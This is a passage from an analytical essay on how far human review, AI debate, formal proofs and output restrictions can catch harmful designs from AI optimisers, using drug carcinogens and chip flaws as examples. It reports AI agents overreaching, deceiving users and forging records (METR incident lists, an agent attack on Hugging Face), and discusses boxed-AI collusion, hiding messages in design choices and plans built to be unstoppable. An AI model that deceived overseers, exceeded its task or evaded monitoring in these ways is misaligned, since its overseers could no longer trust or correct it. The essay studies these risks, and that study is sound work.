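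The danger also depends heavily on whether the score penalises toxicity, rewards it or leaves it out. Urbina and colleagues reported in 2022 that reversing the toxicity term in a drug-discovery program, so that it rewarded harm, was enough to make the program search for poisons. That would be misuse, but the result is also relevant to accidental harm, because much of the program's ordinary safety had come from a single term, which somebody could also forget or base on a poor model.

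### How well models predict cancer

For cancer, that term is likely to be a poor model. FDA researchers published one such model, DeepCarc, in 2021. They trained it on 692 chemicals with known results in rodents and tested it on another 171. It scored 0.43 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which is about what a model would get by judging 70% of carcinogens and 70% of safe chemicals correctly.

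Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate molecules are carcinogens, and that a model with that accuracy screens them. It lets through 30 of the carcinogens and 630 of the others, so the share of carcinogens falls from 10% to 30/660, or about 4.5%. This is useful, but it only about halves the risk. The estimate also assumes that the candidates are random. A search that keeps altering molecules until they pass the screen will find more of the model's mistakes.

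Better software can't fully solve this, because the data are poor. A cancer study in rodents takes two years and costs millions of dollars, so only about 1,500 chemicals have usable results in the best-known public database. When researchers in 2001 compared results for 121 chemicals tested in separate experiments, the results agreed for only 57%. Results in rodents also may not apply to people. For example, saccharin caused bladder tumours in rats through a process that doesn't happen in people.

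Models are much better at predicting whether a chemical will cause mutations in bacteria, because laboratories can test that quickly and have done so for thousands of chemicals. Such a model would have flagged NDMA, since chemists have known for decades that nitrosamines, the family it belongs to, are dangerous. But the model could have helped only if somebody had suspected that NDMA was there. The bacterial test also misses some carcinogens that don't damage DNA directly.

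### Who has to test for cancer

Testing rules differ so much between products that the same molecule might need a long cancer study if it is sold as a drug but none if it is used in a sofa.

| Product | Main requirements before sale | Animal cancer study |
|---|---|---|
| Drug for six months or more of use | Tests for DNA damage, animal studies, trials in people | Normally required |
| Drug for a short course | The same, with shorter animal studies | Usually not required |
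| Industrial chemical in the EU | Registration from 1 tonne a year, with more tests at larger volumes | Only from 1,000 tonnes a year, and only with grounds for concern |
| New industrial chemical in the US | Notice to the Environmental Protection Agency before production | No fixed requirement, but the agency can order tests |
| Ordinary consumer material, such as sofa foam | A general duty to sell safe products, and limits on certain substances | None for the finished material |

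Even some drugs can be exempt from long-term cancer testing. Regulators don't ask for a two-year study of drugs for advanced cancer, because the patients can't wait for it and the risk may take twenty years to appear. Since 2022, international guidelines have also let companies argue from other evidence that a two-year rat study would add nothing useful.

Animal cancer studies can miss substantial risks. A typical study gives each dose to 50 animals of each sex. If none of 50 animals develops a tumour, the risk could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three. Toxicologists compensate by giving some animals the highest dose they can tolerate and then estimating the risk at ordinary doses, as the FDA did for NDMA.

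Drug impurities have separate rules, which normally allow up to 1.5 micrograms a day of a mutagenic impurity in a drug for long-term use, according to *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals*. The limit for NDMA is 0.0959 micrograms a day, about 16 times lower, because it is such a potent carcinogen. Gottlieb and Woodcock pointed out that these limits work only if somebody recognises that the impurity can form.

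The biggest gap is probably in new materials. The EU has so far exempted plastics and other polymers from registration, though not the chemicals used to make them. Suppose an optimiser designs a cheap, strong plastic for water pipes. Rules on drinking water would require tests of what leaches out of it. If a company then used the same plastic for carpets, people could breathe its dust for thirty years. Most of the drinking water tests wouldn't apply to that use, and the optimiser's score wouldn't measure the effects of the dust either.

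### When slow harm becomes a catastrophe

By the FDA's estimate, if a million people took the most contaminated valsartan for four years, there would be about 125 extra cases of cancer among them. That is a serious failure, but to cause a catastrophe, a design would have to do much more harm per person or reach many more people before anybody noticed.

The number of people harmed depends as much on the delay as on the risk. Suppose a material gains a million new users every year and causes cancer in 1% of them after twenty years. When the first cases appear, 20 million people have used it, and about 200,000 of them will get cancer even if sales stop that day. If the cancers took only one year to appear, about 10,000 people would get cancer. A staged release would help only if each stage lasted about as long as the delay, and no company will wait twenty years before selling a product such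 as carpet widely.

Stopping sales may not end the exposure either. Britain banned asbestos in 1999, but much of it is still in buildings, and mesothelioma still kills more than 2,000 people there a year. A sudden withdrawal can also be dangerous. During the valsartan recalls, the FDA worried that frightened patients would stop taking their tablets and have strokes. It later said that stopping was far riskier than the traces of nitrosamines.

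Finally, many designs can share a flaw. After the valsartan recalls, regulators found nitrosamines in other drugs, including the stomach-acid drug ranitidine and the diabetes drug metformin. The manufacturers had all failed to look for the same kind of chemical.

Optimisers could make this more common by producing many new products at once. If people use 100 products that each add an independent cancer risk of 1 in 1,000, about

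1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup> ≈ 9.5%

of them will get cancer as a result. Each product could pass its own trial, and doctors would have great difficulty working out which one had harmed which patient. The risks may not be independent either. If a thousand companies screen their candidates with the same toxicity model, their products will tend to contain whatever kinds of carcinogen that model misses. With nitrosamines, regulators at least had the name of a chemical and could test other drugs for it.

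## What human review can catch

A customer's complaint about one unexplained peak on a graph made it possible for regulators to search other drugs for nitrosamines. Human review depends on someone raising a question like that in time and being able to judge the answer. Karnofsky, who wanted AI systems to work as tools, disagreed with Yudkowsky in 2012 about how much protection such review gives.

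### Show the plan, then decide

Karnofsky's argument, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, has roughly four premises:

- Programmers can separate the step that calculates the best action from the step that carries it out.
- A program that only calculates and displays isn't maximising anything that depends on the user's reaction, so it has no reason to mislead her.
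- The display shows her what the action would lead to. Karnofsky wanted it to include likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that score well.
- She can reject the action, or change the settings and search again.

If all four conditions hold, a terrible plan does no damage, because somebody reads it and rejects it. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misunderstand a question and rank a bad option first. In reply to people who thought a tool would have to act to gather data, he said it could treat its existing data as fixed and print a recommendation to collect more if that would help.

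Yudkowsky's reply focused on the display. A programmer would have to turn "Describe the consequences to the user" into a computation, which is harder than the English makes it sound. One version would model the user, predict how closely her beliefs would match reality after each possible explanation, and pick the explanation with the closest match. This program would be an optimiser that chooses explanations by their predicted effect on a person's beliefs.

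Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease, and it tells him that he will certainly die soon. He believes it and takes his own life. The forecast was accurate, and the disease is gone at no cost. If the score rewarded good outcomes instead of accurate beliefs, the program could raise its score by telling a user something false that led her to do the right thing. Yudkowsky didn't claim that any particular failure was certain, only that the difficulty was hard to see in the English description.

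His other objection is that people may have to take an answer on trust even when the display is honest. If somebody asks Deep Blue why she should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a program recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer, people can't work out for themselves how the protein will fold.

A commenter on the exchange pointed out that a tool would normally choose its answer separately from how to present it. Google Maps draws every route by the same rules and doesn't try out different maps to see which one the driver will accept. A drug-discovery program could likewise report the same items for every molecule, such as its structure, predicted toxicity and closest known relatives. This removes the opportunity for manipulation, but the report contains only what its designers thought a reader would need. Karnofsky therefore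 seems right that there is no reason to expect trickery from a narrow optimiser, though the reader may still not understand what she is approving, and Yudkowsky seems right about that.

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools versus agents* that people would have to judge a very capable tool's plans by the tool's own summaries. If asked to prevent human suffering, the tool would produce long sequences of steps, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, rather than a short list with "kill all humans" next to "cure all diseases". People couldn't train it to summarise such plans by picking the better summaries, because they wouldn't know what the plans really did. They could practise on toy problems and make spot checks, but Armstrong thought this was only a little better than nothing.

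He also noticed that review can change which plans score highest. People would soon stop a plan that starts by killing Abdul and then Beatrice and continues through the whole population. If the score takes account of whether people finish the plan, it favours plans that nobody is able or willing to stop until it is too late. This follows only for a tool that predicts how people will react to its output, like the program that searches for the words that would yield the most paperclips.

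Several readers thought Armstrong had assumed an opaque system when Karnofsky meant a transparent one. One gave the example of a spam filter, whose makers know why the method works and what to adjust, even though nobody can make sense of all its numbers. Another replied that engineers who want a better filter usually move to a method that is harder to understand.

### The stages of review

Reading the plan for a new chip or drug is only the first of several kinds of check, and each kind misses different problems.

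| Stage | A harm it can catch | A harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | A password check that stops at the first wrong letter | The bomb in a generator design, if nobody thinks of bombs |
| Simulation | A signal that will arrive late once the transistors age | Liver damage, if the model has no liver |
| Physical test | An impurity that shows up as a peak | A cancer that takes twenty years to appear |
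| Staged release | A chip fault that ordinary use reveals within weeks | A bomb, if the first users copy and share the plans |
| Monitoring after release | A cluster of a very rare cancer | A small rise in a common cancer |

Reading code and testing it can each catch faults that the other misses. Course slides from the University of Waterloo give the example of a program that does something special only when a hash (a scrambled version) of its input equals 10. If the hash can take 2<sup>32</sup> equally likely values, a million random tests have about a 0.02% chance of triggering that behaviour. A programmer who reads the code sees the condition immediately. Testing is probably better at finding the Pentium's missing table entries, since a reader can overlook gaps in a long table of numbers, while a test that happens to use a missing entry gives a wrong answer.

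How much the stages catch together depends on whether they miss the same things. If five stages each miss 30% of harmful designs independently, about 0.24% (0.3<sup>5</sup>) get past all five, but if every stage misses the same 30%, then 30% get through. Engineers who check a radio chip in the simulator that scored it will repeat that simulator's mistakes. A slow-acting carcinogen can pass every check before general sale because all those checks end within a few years.

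In most technical fields, people rely on repeated attempts as much as on any one check. Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes the usual loop, in which people try a design, see what goes wrong, and revise it until it works. The loop can fix most problems that people can see. It fails on the carcinogen and the bomb because the first bad result comes after the product or the plans have spread.

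Monitoring also fails when the evidence exists but nobody puts it together. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days of the attack by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

### Is checking easier than creating?

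People who are optimistic about review often argue that checking a solution takes less skill and time than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 = 8,633. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check the factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible.

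NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. Wentworth has objected that this shows less than people think, because NP by definition includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

Checking a solution can also be harder than producing it. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but it is very hard to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. Checking becomes easy again if whoever multiplied them also provides the factors. So what human review can catch depends a lot on whether a solution can come with evidence that the reviewer can check.

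Harm usually has such evidence and safety usually doesn't. A design x is harmful if there is some situation s in which it does damage, and harmless only if there is none:

harmful: ∃s D(x, s); harmless: ∀s ¬D(x, s).

One good example is enough to show harm, but showing that there is none requires ruling out every way it could happen. An engineer who suspects that a chip leaks passwords through its timing can find out in an afternoon by measuring the delays. To show that the chip leaks nothing, she would have to rule out leaks through timing, power use, radio emissions and any channel nobody has thought of yet.

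The wording of the reviewer's task matters too. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, shows that discovering which properties a program has is harder than checking a stated property. Similarly, "does the delay depend on the password?" is a much easier assignment than "find out what is wrong with this chip".

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases, and a reader can check it line by line. Even so, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the mistake. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kempe's argument established only that five are enough.

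### Christiano and Wentworth

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano about AI to this question. He thinks that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as his refrigerator or carpet, he would usually find a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers gain little by fixing such flaws. He expects people who delegate research to AI systems to have the same trouble.

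Hindsight doesn't always help either. He imagines a hundred workers who each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is faulty. When the product fails, the worker who built the backup yellow connector widget still doesn't know whether he did his job properly, because finding the faulty part would be a large project of its own.

Christiano's examples come mostly from research. He finds it much easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, and easier to tell that a graphics chip works than to build it. Some of Wentworth's readers also thought he judged his furniture too harshly. A buyer doesn't need the best possible refrigerator, and one reader said that when he studies popular products he mostly finds clever ideas he hadn't appreciated.

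Both pictures can be accurate because they concern different properties. A buyer can easily tell whether a refrigerator keeps milk cold, but she misses properties that don't show in use. Most unscored side effects are of this kind.

In another exchange, Wentworth argued that reviewing papers looks easy only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. If missing an error carried the death penalty, he said, hardly anybody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either. He thought a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to AI.

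That answer works better for agents than for designs. A meaningful chance of being caught can deter a fraudster, and developers can retrain an agent after they catch it once. But the chance of detection doesn't change how toxic a molecule is. If reviewers catch 70% of toxic molecules, the other 30% still reach patients.

Christiano's better argument is that AI systems could help people review. Finding a security hole in a large program is very hard, but once somebody points to one, checking that it is real is usually easy, so AI systems could point out holes for people to check. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had shown them where to look. Wentworth wasn't reassured, because tricks that fool everybody would never turn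 up as examples.

There is also the problem of when to stop. A reviewer who fixes every hole that an AI system reports still doesn't know how many are left. Software inspectors sometimes estimate this by having two people search separately. If one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the two people search independently. The estimate leaves out any flaw that neither of them could recognise.

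### The accelerator nobody can explain

Reviewers have one simple defence, which is to send back anything they can't follow. Christiano has said he would send back a program if he couldn't tell whether it would ever stop running. Almost nothing is lost when the program is short, because the author can write a clearer one.

He also describes a case in which an AI system recommends a particular design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that no human can follow. People can either approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things that the AI could have done for them.

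Some invented figures show why the choice is hard. If a sound design is worth 100 and a flawed one costs 1,000, building it is worthwhile when

100(1 − p) − 1,000p > 0,

where p is the chance of a serious flaw. This means that p has to be below 1/11, or about 9%. A reviewer who understands the design might be able to say that p is 2%. A reviewer who doesn't may know only that it lies somewhere between 1% and 30%, and then the calculation can't settle anything.

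Tests can narrow that range even when nobody can follow the argument, as they do for the radio chips whose layouts engineers can't explain. An accelerator, for example, could run at low power first. The dilemma is worst for designs that people can't test on a small scale, or whose worst effects would come late.

Christiano proposes making the reviewer stronger in such cases. A human, assisted by several copies of the current AI system, supervises the training of a slightly better one. Copies of the better system then become the assistants for the next round. The hope is that the supervising team stays ahead of the system in training, which requires the assistants to remain trustworthy at every step.

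### Asking the AI what to ask

The user in the fusion story failed because he never asked about bombs, so an obvious remedy is to ask the AI what he should be asking. That would probably work in this particular story, because anyone who read the question "could somebody turn this into a bomb?" would see why it matters.

Wentworth thinks this remedy fails for several reasons, the most important being that the user may not be able to judge the AI's answer. Suppose the AI raises the question of bombs itself and explains that the generator is safe because of how it confines the plasma. A user who can't assess that explanation is hardly better off than before. It is also harder to check a claim that the generator can't become a bomb than a claim that it can. If the AI describes how to turn it into a bomb, a physicist can examine that one route, but to confirm that it can't be done, she has to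 consider every route.

Another of Wentworth's reasons is that developers would have to train the system to ask good questions, but they can measure only whether the questions seem good to people. The system could then produce a list that only makes users feel thorough. Wentworth also mentions the habit of spotting a newspaper's errors on subjects we know and then trusting it on subjects we don't. Similarly, a user might catch the AI in a mistake about his garage wiring and still trust it about plasma.

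Bad advice can ruin the process that was supposed to correct it, and acting on a single malicious answer may do permanent damage. This concern is fair if the system has an aim of its own. But a system that merely overlooks things would still add many useful questions to a reviewer's checklist, and consulting it takes little effort.

### Letting two AIs argue

If a reviewer can't judge an answer alone, a second AI system could attack it. In this method, called *debate*, system A defends a claim, system B tries to refute it, and a human judges. The human doesn't need to understand the whole argument. A breaks its claim into smaller claims, B picks the one it considers wrong, and they repeat this with that claim until a single step is small enough for a person to check. If an argument has a million steps and each round divides it into ten parts, six rounds are enough to reach one step.

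This works only if B can find the false part. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described what happens when it can't, and called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains that A may be able to break up a false claim so that only one part is wrong and neither system can feasibly work out which.

The standard example is a claim that a large number is prime. Suppose the number is the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A claims that it has no smaller factors, and supports this by dividing the possible factors into ten ranges and claiming that each range contains none. Nine of those claims are true. B may know that the number isn't prime, because quick tests can show this without revealing a factor. But B has to name the range that contains a factor, and can only guess. Narrowing the ranges to a single candidate would take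 about a thousand rounds, and B would need to guess right in nearly all of them. Almost certainly, the human ends up checking a number that doesn't divide the original, and A wins with a false claim.

The judge can't solve this by distrusting every long argument in which B finds no specific error. A correct long argument would look the same to the judge, so honest systems would start losing.

In the 2025 paper, B gives a probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false part. In the example, B could give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. A then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. If A can't tell the ranges apart either, the range it picks will contain no factor about nine times in ten, as B estimated. A therefore gains nothing by choosing, and B can keep doubting the whole claim without finding the factor.

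The proof depends on a stability assumption, roughly that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. B's estimates may be slightly off, and the errors add up. If there are q parts and each estimate is off by at most 1/q², the total error is at most 1/q. With ten parts that is 0.1, which is tolerable unless a very small error could change the conclusion. This is sometimes true of long technical arguments, because one wrong line is enough to invalidate them.

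Debate could help a lot with designs whose faults someone could in principle work out from existing knowledge, such as a timing leak in a processor. But it can't produce missing facts. If nobody has ever exposed a living thing to a new molecule, no amount of argument between two systems will give the judge data on the molecule's effects over twenty years.

### What reviewers find when somebody measures it

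Experiments with planted errors suggest that expert readers miss many errors. In a 2008 study by Schroter and colleagues, 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, received papers with nine major errors inserted in each. They found an average of 2.58 errors, or about 29%, in the first paper. Training made little difference to how many they found.

Adding reviewers helps if they miss different things. If each reviewer independently has a 71% chance of missing a given error, three reviewers would all miss it 36% of the time and ten would all miss it 3% of the time. In practice some errors are harder to spot than others, and ten reviewers are still likely to miss one that hardly any reviewer recognises.

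In 2025, Son and colleagues tested AI systems on 83 published papers containing 91 natural errors, each serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors. Only about 6% of the problems it reported matched a known error, so a scientist would have had to check about 16 reported problems for each match. Much stronger models have since replaced o3, so these figures probably understate what AI reviewers can do now.

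In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model trained to criticise code caught more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did. People working with the model caught about as many as the model did alone, and they reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

The kind of help reviewers get also matters. In 2025, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check facts in AI answers with an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Better explanations may not solve the problem, since the explanation was part of what led people to rely on the assistant too much.

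All these reviewers were looking for honest mistakes or bugs that a person had planted. Some AI agents also try to avoid detection, and METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) gives some idea of how well they succeed. It lists 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR scored each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, which includes lies to users and attempts to erase evidence, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

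Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents if the companies had applied it.

Five out of 44 isn't a detection rate, mainly because a list of discovered incidents can't include any that nobody detected. METR acknowledges that much more severe incidents may exist. It took 18 of the 44 from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 cases of cheating, and 24 from public documents. Companies contributed the other two anonymously. An AI system did the detailed scoring.

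METR collected the incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a broader assessment, published in May 2026, of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report concludes that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it very robust against security measures. It predicts that this will change substantially within months.

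The companies gave METR unusual access, including to their models' private reasoning, but they could remove confidential details, and any of them could have withdrawn silently. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't very relevant to its conclusions.

Within months, it mattered whether companies applied their monitoring. OpenAI's agents forged their records only clumsily in July, but its staff had seen an alert in June and let the run continue.

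A narrow optimiser's designs, such as molecules or circuit layouts, are easier to review in one respect because they don't actively evade detection, but reviewers still have to know what to look for.

### More designs and less time

A fast optimiser can overwhelm a review process that used to work. As a simple model, suppose that a reviewer who spends t hours on a flawed design finds the flaw with probability

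1 − e<sup>−t/4</sup>.

With ten hours for each design, the reviewer finds 92% of flaws. If the company's optimiser then produces ten times as many designs and the company hires no more reviewers, she has one hour for each and finds 22%. If the number of flawed designs rises from 100 to 1,000 a year, the number she misses rises from about eight to about 780, an increase of about 95 times.

People also tend to review a system less after it has done well. Karnofsky himself expected people to drop particular steps of human review, at least for data collection, once experience showed that the steps worked as intended. That is sensible for a tool that suggests driving routes. But if a team has checked 1,000 designs and found nothing wrong, then by the rule of three, up to about 0.3% of designs could still be harmful, even if the checks are perfect. If the optimiser then produces a million designs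 without review, it could release about 3,000 harmful ones.

Yudkowsky pointed out in 2012 that most software acts directly instead of suggesting actions for a person to approve. A car corrects a skid without waiting for its driver's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Companies leave people out when their advice doesn't seem worth the time and money, and faster optimisers will make that more common. Competition adds to the pressure to leave people out. Christiano thinks that people would rush to use AI even without competitors, though he guesses that the overall problem of controlling AI might then be about a third as large.

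Human review is most dependable for harm that appears quickly in a test somebody has thought to run, while people can still withdraw the design. Examples include an acutely poisonous drug, a chip that fails when it gets hot and, if somebody tests for it, a timing leak. More reviewers, or AI assistants that suggest tests, would catch more of this harm and could partly make up for the larger number of designs, but they would help much less with a slow carcinogen.

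## What formal proof and restricted outputs can add

Two remedies could supplement human review and depend less on a reviewer's judgement. People can restrict a system's output to so little information that it has almost no choice in what it outputs. Or they can make safety part of the formal criterion, so that a design gets no credit without a proof that it is safe.

### Getting a proof out of a hostile genie

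Paul Christiano described an extreme version of the first remedy in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). He imagines a genie far cleverer than all human scientists, which wants to destroy civilisation but can't leave its bottle. Its messages pass through a filter the owner controls. The owner can destroy the genie or release it into another world, and the genie cares more about being released than about harming anybody. Christiano asks how the owner could safely get it to prove a theorem.

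Releasing a valid proof would be too risky, because the genie could pick one that also contains a threat or a trick. So the filter checks the proof, withholds it, and reports only whether the genie supplied a valid one. It always reports after exactly ten minutes, so the genie can't send a signal through its timing.

A series of such answers can still reveal a whole proof. The owner summons a new genie for each question, releases it if the filter reports "yes" and destroys it if the filter reports "no". He asks for a proof one symbol long, then two, and so on until he gets a "yes". Then he works out the symbols in order. Suppose that proofs are strings of 0s and 1s, and that the shortest valid ones are 0111, 1010 and 1100. He asks whether one begins with 0 (yes), 00 (no) and 01 (yes), and continues until he has 0111. No genie can choose 1100 instead, even if that proof contains a trick.

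This takes about two questions per symbol. Christiano also sketches a faster method that needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long. The owner adds random conditions, each ruling out half of all possible proofs, until roughly one valid proof is left. If there are a million valid proofs, about 20 conditions are enough, since 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. The last genie can then send its whole proof, because only one message will get through the filter.

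The weak point is that a genie can answer "no" without proving anything, although a "yes" requires a real proof. If one genie withholds 0111 and a later one withholds 1010, the search ends at 1100. Both genies would be destroyed, which is what they most want to avoid. But commenters argued that very intelligent genies could predict one another's reasoning and cooperate without contact, if a takeover by one of them would benefit the others enough. Christiano defended the scheme for AI systems that care only about something immediate, such as which of two buttons someone presses first. He later added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

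A conspiracy of this kind isn't a concern with a program that only ranks molecules. More relevant here is Christiano's remark that the owner may still be in trouble if a typical solution is dangerous, for instance if almost all cancer cures would also wipe out humanity. The scheme removes the hostile chooser, who was practically certain to pick a dangerous design in the earlier bell-curve example. But if most molecules that kill those cancer cells also damage the heart, the scheme does nothing to prevent the owner from getting one that does.

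### The provability oracle

The dialogue about an AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon ends with a stricter arrangement. People choose a theorem in advance, and the system searches for a proof from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics. It submits the proof to a simple checker, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Only that 1 or 0 gets out, and thermite then destroys the checker.

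Bob, the sceptic in the dialogue, agrees that this might be safe but calls it useless. His colleagues, who work on the theory of safe AI, hardly ever know exactly which theorem they need. He estimates that the oracle would have advanced some fields of mathematics by decades, but his own by only a week or a month. Alice then suggests letting the system propose theorems as well. Bob replies that this would give it a lot of scope to influence how people design AI, so the danger would return.

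Since then, AI systems have become very good at the proving part. Many of them write proofs in Lean, a language whose small central program, the kernel, checks every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a university course, reports that in April 2025 DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. By January 2026, Aleph-Prover had solved 668 of 672.

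The notes also describe a project led by the mathematician Terence Tao, which took 4,694 simple algebraic laws and determined, for every ordered pair, whether the first law implies the second. This gave 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions, all fixed in advance, and Lean verified every answer. An oracle that could output only single bits would have been extremely useful for this project, if people could also ask it to prove that one law doesn't imply another.

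A single bit, meaning a yes or no, is also useful to engineers who already have a design. For example, they can state beforehand the theorem that Google's trimmed circuit gives the same output as the old one for every input, and they only need to know whether it is true. So "useless" was too strong, but Bob's complaint about his own field still seems fair, because proving theorems faster doesn't tell anybody which theorems would make AI safe.

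In practice, mathematicians don't restrict AI systems to one bit of output. They usually want the whole proof, because its ideas may help with other problems. Many also use AI to turn ordinary mathematical sentences into formal statements, which comes close to what Alice suggested. Lean protects them against false proofs but not against the kind of message that worried Christiano.

### From one bit to a design

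An engineer could learn from the oracle's output of 1 that some circuit meets her requirements, but she would still have to find it. A later proposal is meant to extract the circuit itself using *interactive proofs*, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful, untrusted prover.

Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and the prover claims that their colours differ. She hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks the prover whether she did. If the colours are the same, the prover can only guess, and its chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. So 20 correct answers in a row make her almost certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference herself.

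Computer scientists have shown that exchanges of this general kind can settle any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it takes an enormous amount of time. That includes many claims that no solution exists, so a "no" can come with evidence, which it couldn't in Christiano's scheme. The verifier can ask whether any design shorter than a certain length meets the specification, then whether one begins with a particular string, and check every answer. These questions lead to the shortest design, or the first alphabetically if several are equally short, so the system can't choose which one people get.

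The system could still refuse to answer some questions, and so push people towards others. A more ordinary problem is that showing a design is the shortest may take too much computation, because the system has to rule out every shorter one. Nobody knows whether a real system could do this for a design of useful size.

Asking for any design that meets the specification is much easier, but it lets the system choose which one. The 18 × 18 grid for a radio part has 2<sup>324</sup> possible layouts. If only one in a billion (about one in 2<sup>30</sup>) works, there are still 2<sup>294</sup> working layouts. By choosing among them, a system could encode 294 bits of its own, enough for a message of about 60 letters.

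Such a message can't do much in a flat piece of metal. In software or a processor, the same freedom within the specification could be enough for a hidden back door. An optimiser with no goal outside its task has no reason to add one, but also no reason to avoid a harmful design. A tighter specification would allow fewer designs, and fewer harmful ones if its writers chose the right requirements.

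### Refusing designs that come without a proof

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro want to use formal proofs to protect people even from AI systems far more intelligent than humans. They start from *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a formal proof that it will meet certain requirements when run. They propose hardware that checks the proof first and can't run code without a valid one. An untrusted AI may write both the code and the proof, because the hardware only has to check them. One proof checker they mention is only 300 lines long.

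They would apply the same rule to machines that affect the physical world. In their example, terrorists want AI to help them make and release a virus. Drones and DNA synthesisers would not operate without proofs of safety, and an AI that designs biochemicals would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans".

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that nothing weaker than formal proof is enough to ensure safety. Gödel's completeness theorem states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They infer that if there is no proof that a computer is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a powerful AI may find it. The inference is reasonable for a finite machine that the axioms describe fully, although the proof could be far too long for anybody to produce. It can't be applied to an AI's effects on a patient, because nobody has a set of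 axioms that describes a patient.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's output affects the world. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the output meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't. The paper describes a range of options for each part, and those for the specification run from a few handwritten rules to a complete account of what people want.

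A perfect verifier doesn't help if the specification is wrong. The Lean course notes illustrate this with a theorem meant to state that every prime number above 2 is odd. By mistake, its formal version covers only prime numbers equal to 4. No prime equals 4, so the statement has no counterexamples and Lean accepts the proof. A drug company could make the same mistake by proving that a molecule is safe in every patient who meets conditions that no patient can meet.

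### What would "does not cause cancer" mean?

Suppose that the cancer program may output only drugs with a proof that they don't cause cancer. The specification can't require that no user ever gets cancer, because about a third of people do anyway. It has to compare the same person's risk with and without the drug. Using the limit that regulators apply to impurities, we could write

P(cancer within 70 years if she takes it) − P(cancer within 70 years if she doesn't) ≤ 1/100,000.

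Somebody must then decide whom "she" refers to. If she is an average user, a drug could pass even though it is dangerous for a few people. For example, if one person in 1,000 has a gene that gives her a 1% risk from the drug, this adds only 1 in 100,000 to the average risk. If the limit applies to every individual, the model must cover every combination of genes, illnesses and other medicines. The specification also has to cover the tablet as the factory makes it, because a proof about the valsartan molecule would not have covered the NDMA that came from the production process.

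These are hard decisions, but a committee could make them. The world model is a much bigger obstacle, because a proof is only ever about some particular model of human biology:

| Biological model | What a proof would establish | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The cancer program's separate cells | The modelled healthy cells survive | Anything that involves organs or takes decades |
| A trained predictor of carcinogens | The predictor classifies the drug as safe | Every carcinogen the predictor gets wrong |
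| Rules that toxicologists have checked, such as a ban on nitrosamines | The tablet breaks none of the rules | Carcinogens that work in a way no rule covers |
| The physics of a whole body | The added risk is low for that body | Differences between that body and real patients |

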